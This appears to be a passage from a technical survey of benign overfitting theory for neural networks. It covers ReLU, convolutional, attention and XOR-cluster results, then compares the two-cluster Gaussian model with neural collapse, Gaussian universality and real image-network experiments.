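The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ỹf(x)), has zero gradient once a point's margin reaches 1. Some points then stop contributing while others continue, so the ratio between their weights in the gradient is unbounded and the balancing argument fails. In *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, George, Murray and colleagues (2023) instead count how often correctly and wrongly labelled points update each hidden unit. They use the ordinary ReLU activation, max(0, t). They scale every input to length 1 and make the noise perpendicular to the signal, so a perfect classifier exists for any signal strength.

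The table restates their three theorems in the units of the two-cluster model, leaving out constants. Here k is the number of wrong labels, and the error is measured against the true clusters.

| Signal ‖μ‖² | Labels fitted | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| below √(p/n) | all | at least 1/8 |
| from √(p log n) to p/n | all | at most exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p) |
| from p/n to p/k | only the correct ones | at most exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p) |

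The range in the second row, where overfitting is benign, is empty unless p exceeds about n² log n. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 points, its lower limit would be 215 and its upper limit only 100. The theorems also do not cover the range between √(p/n) and √(p log n), where linear classifiers can overfit benignly.

A linear interpolator has no counterpart to the third row. When the signal is strong (κ well above 1), the minimum-norm interpolator still fits every wrong label, which puts a lower bound on r. In the ReLU network, the many correctly labelled points push the weights so strongly in the direction of the signal that a mislabelled point eventually activates no hidden unit. The output on that point is then exactly zero, the point stops contributing to the gradient, and training ends with a loss of 1 on it. To fit a wrong label, the network needs a hidden unit that stays active on that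 point throughout training, which George and colleagues call a carrier. Most of the proof for the benign case shows that such units exist.

### The signal-and-noise patch model

Convolutional networks apply the same weight vectors (filters) to many small patches of an image. Usually only some patches bear on the label. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, model this with an input made of two patches in random order. One patch is the signal, yμ, and the other is a Gaussian noise vector ξ that is independent of the label. With noise of variance 1 in each of p dimensions, the signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/√p, the length of the signal patch relative to the typical length of the noise patch.

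Each filter w contributes φ(⟨w,yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w,ξ⟩) to the output, with a fixed positive or negative sign, and the activation is φ(t) = max(0, t)^h. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of μ and of the training noise vectors to a filter, so at any time

w = w₀ ± γμ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρᵢξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where w₀ is the random starting value. The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρᵢ how far it has memorised the noise of point i. A network can reach zero training error by increasing either.

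Cao and colleagues proved their theorems for h above 2, where training is a race between the two. The signal appears in every training point, so γ receives pushes from all of them. Each noise vector appears in only one point, which has weight 1/n in the average loss. While outputs are small, a filter's response A to the signal and its response B to one noise vector grow per step in proportion to

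‖μ‖²A^(h−1) and (p/n)B^(h−1).

Larger responses grow faster. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀, the signal response begins at about σ₀‖μ‖ and the noise response at about σ₀√p. The growth equations imply that the signal response reaches 1 after a time proportional to σ₀^(−(h−2))‖μ‖^(−h), and the noise response after a time proportional to nσ₀^(−(h−2))p^(−h/2). The noise time divided by the signal time is n·SNR^h.

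The network therefore learns the signal first if n·SNR^h is well above 1. Its outputs become large and the loss gradients shrink while the noise coefficients are still near their starting size, so the test loss is close to zero. If n·SNR^h is well below 1, the network memorises the noise first, and the loss gradients become too small for it to learn the signal. The training loss still goes to zero, but the test loss stays at a constant level. The theorem leaves only a narrow band around n·SNR^h = 1 unresolved. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett point out that the labels in this version are all correct, so a network that learns the signal has no wrong labels to overfit. The theorem also requires very high dimension. For h = 3, p must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, or about 10¹² for 100 points and ten filters.

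Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added label flips and used the ordinary ReLU, h = 1. They prove that, for some constants, the test error is at most η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)) when n‖μ‖⁴ is above a multiple of p, and at least η + 0.1 when it is below a smaller multiple. The threshold, ‖μ‖ of order (p/n)^(1/4), is the same as for linear classifiers.

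The slope of the ReLU is constant wherever it is active, so a larger response does not grow faster. Both coefficients grow steadily, in a ratio of about κ, so the network learns the signal and memorises the noise together. On a new input, the two contribute in about the same proportions as in a linear interpolator with small κ, which is why the threshold is the same. Kou and colleagues call the transition sharp, but this is true only up to constants. In the linear running example, the error falls gradually as the signal crosses the threshold.

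The table compares the signal each activation needs, again omitting constants and logarithms. The figures for the running example indicate only how the thresholds differ, since the theorems require far more than 10,000 dimensions.

| Activation | Signal ‖μ‖² needed | Value for n = 100, p = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, t) | √(p/n) | 10 |
| max(0, t)² | p/n | 100 |
| max(0, t)³ | p/n^(2/3) | 464 |

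### Flipping labels on purpose

The middle row comes from Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), who ask in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* what can help a network generalise when the signal is below the threshold. In their version of the patch model, the training labels are correct. Ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the test error stays at 0.24 or more.

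Huang and colleagues modify gradient descent so that at every step it flips each training label with a small probability, drawing new flips each time. The noise coefficient ρᵢ, which measures how much the network has memorised the noise in point i, depends on a single label. Once the network fits point i confidently, a flip of that label produces a large loss and a large gradient that reduces ρᵢ, so memorisation stalls at a constant level. The signal coefficient keeps growing because it sums gradient contributions from all n points, only a few of which have flipped labels at any step. The test error falls to at most 2 exp(−Cp/n²) for some constant C, while the training loss stays at a constant level, so the benefit comes from preventing interpolation. In experiments with the image network VGG-16, the advantage over ordinary gradient descent widened as they added noise to the images.

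This rescue is possible because the signal patch in the patch model is exactly μ or −μ in every example. The training set therefore reveals μ however short μ is, and harmful overfitting here is a failure of the algorithm. In the two-cluster model, noise is added to the signal itself, and no method performs well when ‖μ‖² is below about √(p/n). The result for the patch model again requires high dimension, since the conditions on the starting weights can all hold at once only if p is at least of order n⁴, or roughly 100 million for 100 points.

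### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention layers. An attention layer takes an input split into pieces called tokens and outputs a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. In the simplest classification version, some tokens carry the signal and the others contain only noise. The layer can then fit a mislabelled example by putting more weight on that example's noise tokens.

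Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, prove that a single-head attention layer can overfit benignly after only two steps of gradient descent. They also give conditions under which the minimum-norm and maximum-margin interpolators overfit benignly, and show that a sufficiently large signal-to-noise ratio is both necessary and sufficient for this. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) adds a linear layer after the attention layer and divides training with flipped labels into stages. After initialisation, the network either learns the signal and converges, in which case overfitting is benign, or learns noise and then diverges, in which case it is harmful.

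*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses training on inputs that an adversary has altered slightly to raise the loss. Overfitting is benign for both ordinary and altered test inputs if n·SNR² is at least a constant and the alterations are smaller than about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of a hidden dimension.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which a transformer receives labelled examples as context and must label a new one, the query. When only the context contained wrong labels, the model memorised them and still predicted well in nearly every setting, although this took longer in higher dimensions. When some query labels were wrong too, increasing the dimension could reduce accuracy to chance unless the signal also grew.

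### Four clusters that no linear classifier can separate

The results above mostly concern tasks that a linear classifier could solve, and the leaky ReLU network turned out to be equivalent to one. A linear classifier cannot solve the XOR arrangement, in which the clusters at ±μ₁ have label +1 and those at ±μ₂ have label −1. If it is right on most of the cluster at μ₁, it is wrong on just as much of the cluster at −μ₁, so its error is exactly one half whatever its direction. Glasgow and colleagues' margin guarantees for this problem assumed clean labels and did not show that gradient descent reaches a suitable network.

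Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, follow gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network when a small constant share of the labels is wrong. They prove three things about large training sets:

- After a single step, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and its test error is close to 0.5.
- From about n^0.01 steps onwards, its error against the true labels is at most exp(−cn^0.99‖μ‖⁴/p), which is close to zero.
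- It fits all the training labels throughout, up to step √n.

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. It was first seen in transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks. Some explanations rely on weight decay, which Xu and colleagues do not use. They describe their result as the first proof of benign overfitting in a neural network classifier when the classes are not linearly separable.

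The first step produces a linear classifier. Because the starting weights are tiny, each hidden unit becomes, up to scale and sign, the sum of ỹᵢxᵢ over the roughly half of the training points that happened to activate it. Units with positive and negative outer signs point in opposite directions, and since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, their bends cancel when there are many of them. The whole network then computes approximately

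(α/(8n)) ⟨Σ ỹᵢxᵢ, x⟩,

which is the averaging classifier. In high dimension this classifier fits any labels through the noise. The signal almost cancels, because the two clusters with label +1 contribute μ₁ and −μ₁ in nearly equal numbers.

The later steps depend on small imbalances in the starting weights. By chance, each unit is typically active on about √n more points from one of the clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁ than from the other. If its outer sign is positive, each step pulls it further towards the favoured cluster, and its alignment grows in proportion to the number of steps t. Units with a negative outer sign barely move along μ₁, because the pulls from the two clusters nearly cancel. The ratio of their alignment to that of the favoured positive units is at most of order 1/t + √((log n)/n). After a modest number of steps, the positive units therefore determine the output near ±μ₁, and by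 the same argument the negative units determine it near ±μ₂. In a simulation, the network's boundary was nearly straight after one step and separated all four clusters after 15.

The theorem covers only the first √n steps because its proof requires the loss weights of all training points to stay almost equal, whereas a constant ratio suffices for two clusters. Behaviour in longer training is unproved. The dimension requirement is also far stricter than for two clusters. Together, the conditions p ≥ Cn²‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖² ≥ Cn^0.51√p imply that p is at least n^5.02, or about 11 billion for 100 points, even if C were 1.

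Generalisation is not always delayed on XOR data. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett in which the clusters lie further apart. There the network learned the four clusters first, and stopping early gave nearly perfect accuracy on the true labels while the training error was still close to the fraction of flipped labels.

### From one input dimension to many

Benign overfitting in these theorems depends on each memorised point having almost no influence on new inputs. In low dimensions, a new input often falls close to a mislabelled training point. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, isolate this effect in a task where the correct label is always +1, each training label is flipped to −1 with probability η, and a two-layer ReLU network fits all the training labels.

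When the inputs are spread evenly over an interval, overfitting is tempered. For large n, any network that satisfies the KKT conditions has an error against the true label between a constant times η⁵ and a constant times √η. The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring training points that all have the wrong label, which occur with frequency about η⁵. Within each such run, the network must output a negative value over a whole segment between two neighbours. For the upper bound, the labels of neighbouring points disagree about ηn times, up to a constant, so a network with about that many units can fit them, and a VC-dimension bound then gives √η.

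At η = 0.1, these bounds are 0.00001 and 0.32 without their constants, so they constrain the error only loosely. Under the stronger assumption that training finds a local minimum of the margin problem, the error is proportional to η, as it is for the one-nearest-neighbour rule. Neither result depends on the network's width once the network is wide enough to fit the labels.

Overfitting is benign when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere whose dimension grows fast enough with n. For networks whose margin is within a constant factor of the maximum, the error shrinks exponentially with the dimension. The proof depends on bias terms, which let the network output +1 on most inputs. Kornowski and colleagues show that without these terms, overfitting can be catastrophic even in this simple task. In their experiments at intermediate dimensions, the behaviour shifted gradually from tempered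 to benign. This fits an earlier experiment by Mallinar and colleagues, who found tempered overfitting in ten dimensions, with an error nearly proportional to η.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more data cannot make up for a low dimension. The paper studies smooth functions in a fixed dimension that fit noisy labels exactly. It measures smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives. For a range of smoothness levels, every interpolating function whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has an excess error that stays above a positive constant as the sample size n grows.

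In a fixed dimension, each of n training points has about 1/n of the space to itself. A smooth function that fits a wrong label is also wrong in a neighbourhood around that point, which takes up a fixed fraction of the point's share. The number of wrong labels grows in proportion to n, so the total volume where the function is wrong does not shrink. The theorem applies to functions with a nearly minimal norm. It does not show whether gradient descent can find a benign solution for a network with more weights than training points when there are also more training points than input dimensions, a question Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett posed in 2022.

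## How far the model matches real networks

In the two-cluster model, the inputs represent the features that a network computes, and the interpolating classifier represents a network trained until it fits every label. Researchers have tested both comparisons on image data.

### Are learned features Gaussian clusters?

A deep classifier usually ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer uses a weight vector for each class to score the features, and the network picks the class with the highest score. If the features of each class formed a round Gaussian cloud, the two-cluster model would describe the last layer of a two-class network exactly.

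In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three standard types on seven image datasets, and kept training long after the networks had fitted nearly every label. The features of each class drew together around their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, moved towards having equal lengths and equal angles between them, with the angles as wide as possible. Each class's weight vector lined up with that class's mean, and the network increasingly picked the class whose mean was nearest to the input's features. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse.

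The cosine between any two class means tends to −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. This is about −0.11 for ten classes and −1 for two. With two classes, the means are therefore opposite each other and the classifier points from one to the other, as in the model, where the means are μ and −μ.

The noise around the centres is much larger in the model than in a collapsed network. In the running example at ‖μ‖² = 36, the squared length of the noise is 10,000/36, or about 280, times the squared length of the signal. Neural collapse drives this ratio towards zero on the training set, and a ratio below 1 would put κ above n. The model also fits wrong labels differently. A mislabelled point stays in its true cluster, and the linear classifier uses the point's noise to fit the label. In a collapsed network that fits every recorded label, the features of a mislabelled image lie next to the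 mean of its recorded class, because the earlier layers, which the two-cluster model lacks, have already memorised the label.

Features collapse less on test images than on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the ratio of within-class to between-class spread on the training and test images of five datasets. The ratio fell close to zero on many of the training sets but never became negligible on a test set. The last layer therefore learns from features that are much more tightly clustered than those it later classifies. The formula for r in the two-cluster model assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

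Other researchers have studied whether non-Gaussian features still behave like Gaussian clusters in the calculations that matter. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as…*, studied images from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns Gaussian noise into pictures. Each layer of the generator, and of the network that computes the features, can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so smooth functions of the resulting features vary little around their averages, as they do for Gaussian vectors. Seddik and colleagues prove that, when n and p grow in proportion, the Gram matrix of such features has, to first order, the same eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors as that of a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances.

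Three networks' features for 1,500 generated images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers had Gram matrices whose spectra and two leading eigenvectors closely agreed with those of a matching Gaussian mixture. The same was true for real photographs. This matters because the minimum-norm interpolator depends on the training inputs through the inverse of the Gram matrix. However, the matching mixture uses the covariances measured from the features, so the result does not support the plain model with equal noise in every direction.

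### Where Gaussian predictions break

The test error also depends on how new inputs are distributed along w, which the Gram matrix does not settle. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, study regularised linear models with n and p in proportion, and split the output on a new input into two parts:

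⟨w,x⟩ ≈ ⟨w̄,x⟩ + αG,

where w̄ is the average of w over training sets, G is a standard normal draw and α is a constant. The two-cluster model has the same split, with αG in the role of the memorising part. That part is close to Gaussian whatever the data look like, because it adds up many small contributions. The part along w̄ keeps the shape of the data in that one direction. The output is therefore Gaussian only if the data are Gaussian along w̄.

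On MNIST digits, a Gaussian with the right mean and variance gave the wrong distribution of outputs and the wrong error. A corrected formula matched the distribution. Its derivation rests on a conjecture that extends Gordon's inequality to non-Gaussian data. The derivation also requires a regulariser, so it does not cover interpolators.

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian Data All You Need?*, study when a single Gaussian cloud can replace a mixture. If the clusters have equal covariances and the labels come from a linear function unrelated to the cluster means, the replacement gives the same training and test errors. Even a small correlation between the labels and the means usually makes the errors differ. In the two-cluster model the label is the cluster, so the correlation is total and a single cloud would miss the main effect.

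Pesce and colleagues also tested the Gaussian formulas on real images, replacing the true classes with labels from a random linear function. After a random nonlinear transformation of the images, the formulas matched the errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and greyscale CIFAR-10. On untransformed CIFAR-10 images, the formula for least squares still matched the training error but was clearly wrong about the test error. These tests support Gaussian formulas for real inputs, but not for real labels, which they did not use.

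Newer tests are equally mixed. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) derives a formula for Gaussian data that works on some real datasets but not others, and describes the ones where it works only as "Gaussian enough". *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) identifies the square loss as a case where training on non-Gaussian clusters gives much the same classifier as training on Gaussian ones. According to *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025), that classifier can still have a different error on the real distribution than on the Gaussian one.

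The same 2025 paper finds that Gaussian predictions can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian, once the number of random features grows faster than in proportion. In *Exploiting Stability-Plasticity Asymmetry in Pretrained Detectors for Incremental Object Detection* (2025), histograms of single features from a trained object detector roughly follow Gaussian curves. This evidence is weak because it covers only two categories and a few features, and features that are individually Gaussian need not be jointly Gaussian.

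### Is overfitting benign in practice?

The direct test is to keep training a real network after it has fitted its data and measure its error on new images. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, call overfitting benign if performance on held-out images does not drop as the network fits more of its training images. This criterion is easier to check than convergence to the Bayes error, which is unknown.

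A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, fitted the training images with no drop in held-out performance. A ResNet50 was then trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90. Its held-out loss rose as it fitted more of the training set, and the best model came from the middle of training.

A network's loss can rise only because it has become overconfident, so it helps to look at accuracy too. Papyan and colleagues report test accuracy both when a network has fitted nearly all its training images and at the end of training. Accuracy rose between these points in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and network. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, where ResNet152 fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet201 fell from 65.04% to 62.38%, while VGG19 improved from 47.26% to 50.12%. The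 declines on ImageNet are small but hard to dismiss, because Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate with the best final test error for every combination, which favours late improvement.

Wen and colleagues suspect wrong labels. ImageNet contains mislabelled images and images that show several objects but carry one label. They prove a theorem for the two-cluster model in which p is a fixed multiple of n and ‖μ‖ is at least a constant times √(log n). Training uses stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, which converges to the maximum-margin classifier. Measured against the true clusters, the errors behave as follows, for some constants c:

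- With clean labels, the error of the maximum-margin classifier is at most of order n^(−c).
- With flipped labels, its error stays above a positive constant, however large n is.
- With flipped labels and early stopping, the error is again at most of order n^(−c).

The lower bound follows from averaging the label-flipped training points in the positive cluster, of which there are about ηn/2. Their average is μ plus a noise vector of length about √(2p/(ηn)). An interpolator puts all these points on the negative side of its boundary, so their average is on that side too. If μ is on the positive side, the boundary must pass between μ and the average, so its distance from μ is at most √(2p/(ηn)). When p/n is fixed, this distance does not grow with n or with the signal, so a constant share of new inputs falls on the wrong side.

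Early stopping avoids the problem because, after one pass with very small steps, the weights are close to a multiple of the averaging classifier Σ ỹᵢxᵢ, which gives points with flipped labels no extra weight.

The constant in the theorem can be very small. The inequality that determines the maximum margin when n and p grow in proportion gives the exact limit. The table shows the share of new inputs that the maximum-margin classifier assigns to the wrong cluster when the clusters are infinitely far apart.

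| Flip rate η | p = 2n | p = 5n | p = 10n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.4 | 39% | 34% | 27% |

Wen and colleagues used η = 0.4 in their main simulation, with ‖μ‖ = 40 and n and p between 16 and 512, and the damage was easy to see. Mislabelling a tenth of the data would do little harm once p reaches 10n. ResNet50 has about 20 weights per ImageNet image, so if the number of weights played the role of p, the theorem would predict almost no damage from a moderate amount of label noise. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how p in the linear model relates to the size of a network. The theorem explains why overfitting can stop being benign, but it does not account for the size of the effect on ImageNet.

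Their control experiments give better support for the role of label noise. They replaced between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained ResNet18 again. Held-out accuracy now rose and then fell during training, more sharply with more noise. They then fixed the share of random labels at 20% and varied the width of another ResNet by a factor of four. Accuracy at the best epoch hardly depended on width, but accuracy at the end of training increased with it. This agrees with the linear model, in which memorising wrong labels reduces accuracy less as dimensions are added, and early stopping works at any size.

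### Deep networks usually overfit in a tempered way

Mallinar and colleagues, who introduced the terms, also found that deep networks trained to interpolate noisy labels were tempered, while those stopped early were benign. Zhang and colleagues reported that test error climbs steadily with the share of corrupted labels, which also suggests that interpolating networks are tempered.

In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), Nakkiran and Bansal studied which mistakes an interpolating network makes. They relabelled 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set as cats. A ResNet that fitted these labels classified about 30% of new dogs as cats, and the other classes were unaffected. It reproduced the label noise on new images at about the training rate, as a one-nearest-neighbour rule would.

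The two-cluster model cannot produce this pattern, because a boundary through the origin has the same error rate on both clusters, however the flipped labels are split between them. If 30% of the positive cluster and none of the negative cluster had wrong labels, the minimum-norm interpolator in the running example at ‖μ‖² = 36 would misclassify about 2% of new inputs from each cluster. A memorised label has almost no effect on other inputs in the model, whereas in the ResNet it affects other images of the same kind.

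### How many dimensions does a real problem have?

Most benign overfitting theorems require p to be at least of order n². Several quantities in a real network could correspond to p, and the table compares them.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | ImageNet, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images n | 50,000 | 1.2 million |
| Numbers in one input image | 3,072 | about 150,000 |
| Features before the last layer | 512 | 2,048 |
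| Weights in the network | about 11 million | about 25 million |
| n² | 2.5 billion | 1.4 trillion |

No candidate for the dimension comes close to n². The input and last-layer feature dimensions are both below n, so a linear classifier on either could not fit arbitrary labels. Karhadkar and colleagues similarly object that almost all such theory for neural networks requires the dimension to far exceed the number of points.

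The number of weights is the most favourable choice of dimension. It exceeds n log n, which is about 540,000 for CIFAR-10 and 17 million for ImageNet, so the weaker condition of Wang and Thrampoulidis holds if its constants are small. Counting weights as dimensions makes sense for extremely wide networks, which behave like linear models with one feature per weight. This is less clearly justified for a ResNet of ordinary width, whose features change during training.

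### One signal direction, fixed in advance

The plain model has a single signal direction, and the best classifier points along it. Neither is essential. With C classes the means span up to C − 1 directions, and there are versions of the theory for several clusters. Unequal noise tilts the best classifier away from μ. Yaakoubi and colleagues show that, for ridge-type penalties, the average weight vector is proportional to

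(λI + νC_N)⁻¹μ,

where C_N is the noise covariance, λ the penalty and ν a positive number that the training problem determines. The classifier thus shrinks the loud directions, as in the comparison of ridge regression and interpolation by Wang and Thrampoulidis.

A more serious restriction is that the model fixes the features before training. Pesce and colleagues cite a result by Ba and colleagues on two-layer networks whose first-layer weights start out random. Gaussian formulas remain accurate if gradient descent trains those weights for a few steps, but fail if it trains them for many, as the network begins to learn its own features.

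Learned features also depend on the training labels. Hui and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to tell animals from objects, and then fine-tuned it to recognise the individual classes. The further the features had collapsed in the first stage, the lower the accuracy in the second. In the extreme case, where every animal has exactly the same features, no classifier built on them could tell a cat from a horse. The two-cluster model cannot reproduce this loss of accuracy, because training does not change its inputs.

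### Wrong labels and rare examples

In the model, labels flip at random, whereas real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on ambiguous images. This difference alone does not undermine the theory, because Chatterji and Long's theorem holds even when an adversary picks the small share of labels to flip.

The larger difference is that memorising never helps in the model. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) argues that on real data it often does. Feldman also models data as a mixture, but one with many small groups whose frequencies vary widely, such as unusual breeds or camera angles. Many groups appear only once in the training set, and a learner cannot tell whether such an example is rare or mislabelled. If it ignores the label, it will probably misclassify new members of the group, and if the label is right, memorising it is the only way to learn about the group.

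Ignoring rare examples can reduce accuracy substantially because there are so many of them. Suppose that n = 100 and 20% of inputs come from 100 rare groups, each with a frequency of 0.2%. The training set will contain examples from about 18 of these groups, and a new input has a 3.6% chance of belonging to one of those 18. A learner that ignored all these examples could lose up to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

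Whether memorising one example helps with the next depends on how similar the members of a group are. The two-cluster calculation extends to this case. Suppose that a rare group lies in the positive cluster, but its correct label is −1, and its inputs share an extra component ν, so that x = μ + ν + z. The interpolator treats the one training example like a flipped label whose noise is ν + z. On a new member of the group, the output in the direction of the correct label is about

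(1 + s)‖ν‖²/(p + ‖ν‖²) − s.

If ν = 0, the output is −s, and memorising the label does not help classify the rest of the group. The output becomes positive when ‖ν‖² exceeds sp. In the running example at ‖μ‖² = 36, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.18 between two members of the group. At a cosine of about one third, the classifier gets about 98% of new members right. Unrelated noise vectors have a cosine of about 0.01. One memorised example can therefore be enough for a whole group, but only if its members are far more similar than the model's independent noise would make them.

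*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) changes the signal-and-noise patch model by letting the noise differ between classes. A network can then use memorised "noise" as a feature, which improves accuracy on rare examples.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail argument. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data and scored each example by how much more often a network gave it its recorded label when it was in the training set than when it was not. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, removing the highest-scoring examples from the training set reduced test accuracy by more than removing equally many random ones. They also found that memorising a training image can help a network generalise, because some memorised images closely resemble a test image that the network classifies correctly only if it has trained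 on the memorised one.

### Training that stops before interpolation

The theory concerns classifiers that fit every training label, but Wen and colleagues note that state-of-the-art models often do not, despite having more weights than examples. Hui and colleagues add that models trained on internet text often see each example less than once on average. In single-pass training, each text is new to the model when it first appears, so the training loss estimates the loss on new text.

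Hui and colleagues also cite experiments in which image models trained for less than one epoch on fresh data performed as well as models that interpolated their training data. The good performance of the models trained for less than one epoch cannot depend on benign overfitting, because they had not overfitted.

Language also has a lot of what would count as label noise in the two-cluster model, since many next words are possible after most sentences. Wen and colleagues trained a small transformer on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of English text, for thousands of epochs, and it overfitted badly. This suggests that repeating a small corpus harms language models, but it does not show how a large model behaves when only a small part of its training data is repeated.

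### Two readings of the comparison

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of models with more parameters than examples are not special to neural networks. A flexible model can show all three if it is biased towards simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones. One of Wilson's examples is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, which can fit pure noise exactly and still describes structured data well. Another is a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with no learned features, which reproduces the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found when they corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. On this reading, the two-cluster model is another simple method that shows behaviour once thought peculiar to deep learning.

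The opposing reading is that such models leave out feature learning, which accounts for most of the performance of real networks. Results from Zhang and colleagues are useful to both sides. They fitted the CIFAR-10 training labels exactly with a kernel method, which is linear in a fixed set of features. Its test error was 46% on raw pixels and 17% on features from a convolutional layer with random, untrained filters. Papyan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, also without data augmentation, and got errors of 9% to 11%.

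Most of the improvement over raw pixels therefore came from the hand-designed convolutional structure, and learned features removed a further third or more of the remaining error. This comparison probably understates the benefit of learned features, since it uses small images and no pretraining on other data. But it shows that a method can interpolate and generalise without learning any features, so feature learning cannot explain benign overfitting itself.

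The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Wilson also lists representation learning among the things that do set deep learning apart. The first reading is about why fitting the training set exactly need not ruin a classifier, which the model does explain. The second is about why networks are accurate. In the two-cluster model, accuracy depends on ‖μ‖, which the theorist sets by hand but a network has to create by finding features that separate the classes.

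The table sorts what researchers observe in real networks by whether the two-cluster model with a linear classifier shows it too.

| Observation in real networks | In the two-cluster model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training fits wrong or random labels exactly | Any labels fit once p is at least n | Reproduced |
| Test error stays low despite wrong labels | Holds when the signal is strong and p/n is large | Reproduced |
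| Norm-based bounds are vacuous and barely track the test error | The margin bound stays above 1 while the error falls | Reproduced |
| Early stopping beats interpolation on noisy labels | Holds, most clearly when p is a small multiple of n | Reproduced |
| Wider networks tolerate wrong labels better | Holds for larger p/n, until the added noise hides the signal | Partly reproduced |
| Test error falls again beyond the interpolation peak | The second fall is short unless added dimensions carry signal | Partly reproduced |
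| Overfitting is tempered | Occurs when p/n is fixed or the signal is at the threshold, but not with errors at the rate of the flips | Partly reproduced |
| Features resemble Gaussian clusters | The Gram matrix can match, but outputs on new inputs often do not | Partly reproduced |
| A network memorises first and generalises later | Needs a nonlinear network and four clusters | Absent |
| Wrong labels in one class harm only that class | Both clusters always have the same error | Absent |
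| Memorising rare examples improves accuracy | Needs groups of inputs that share part of their noise | Absent |
| Training features collapse onto their class means | Inputs never change during training | Absent |
| Features learned on one task help or hurt on another | There are no learned features | Absent |
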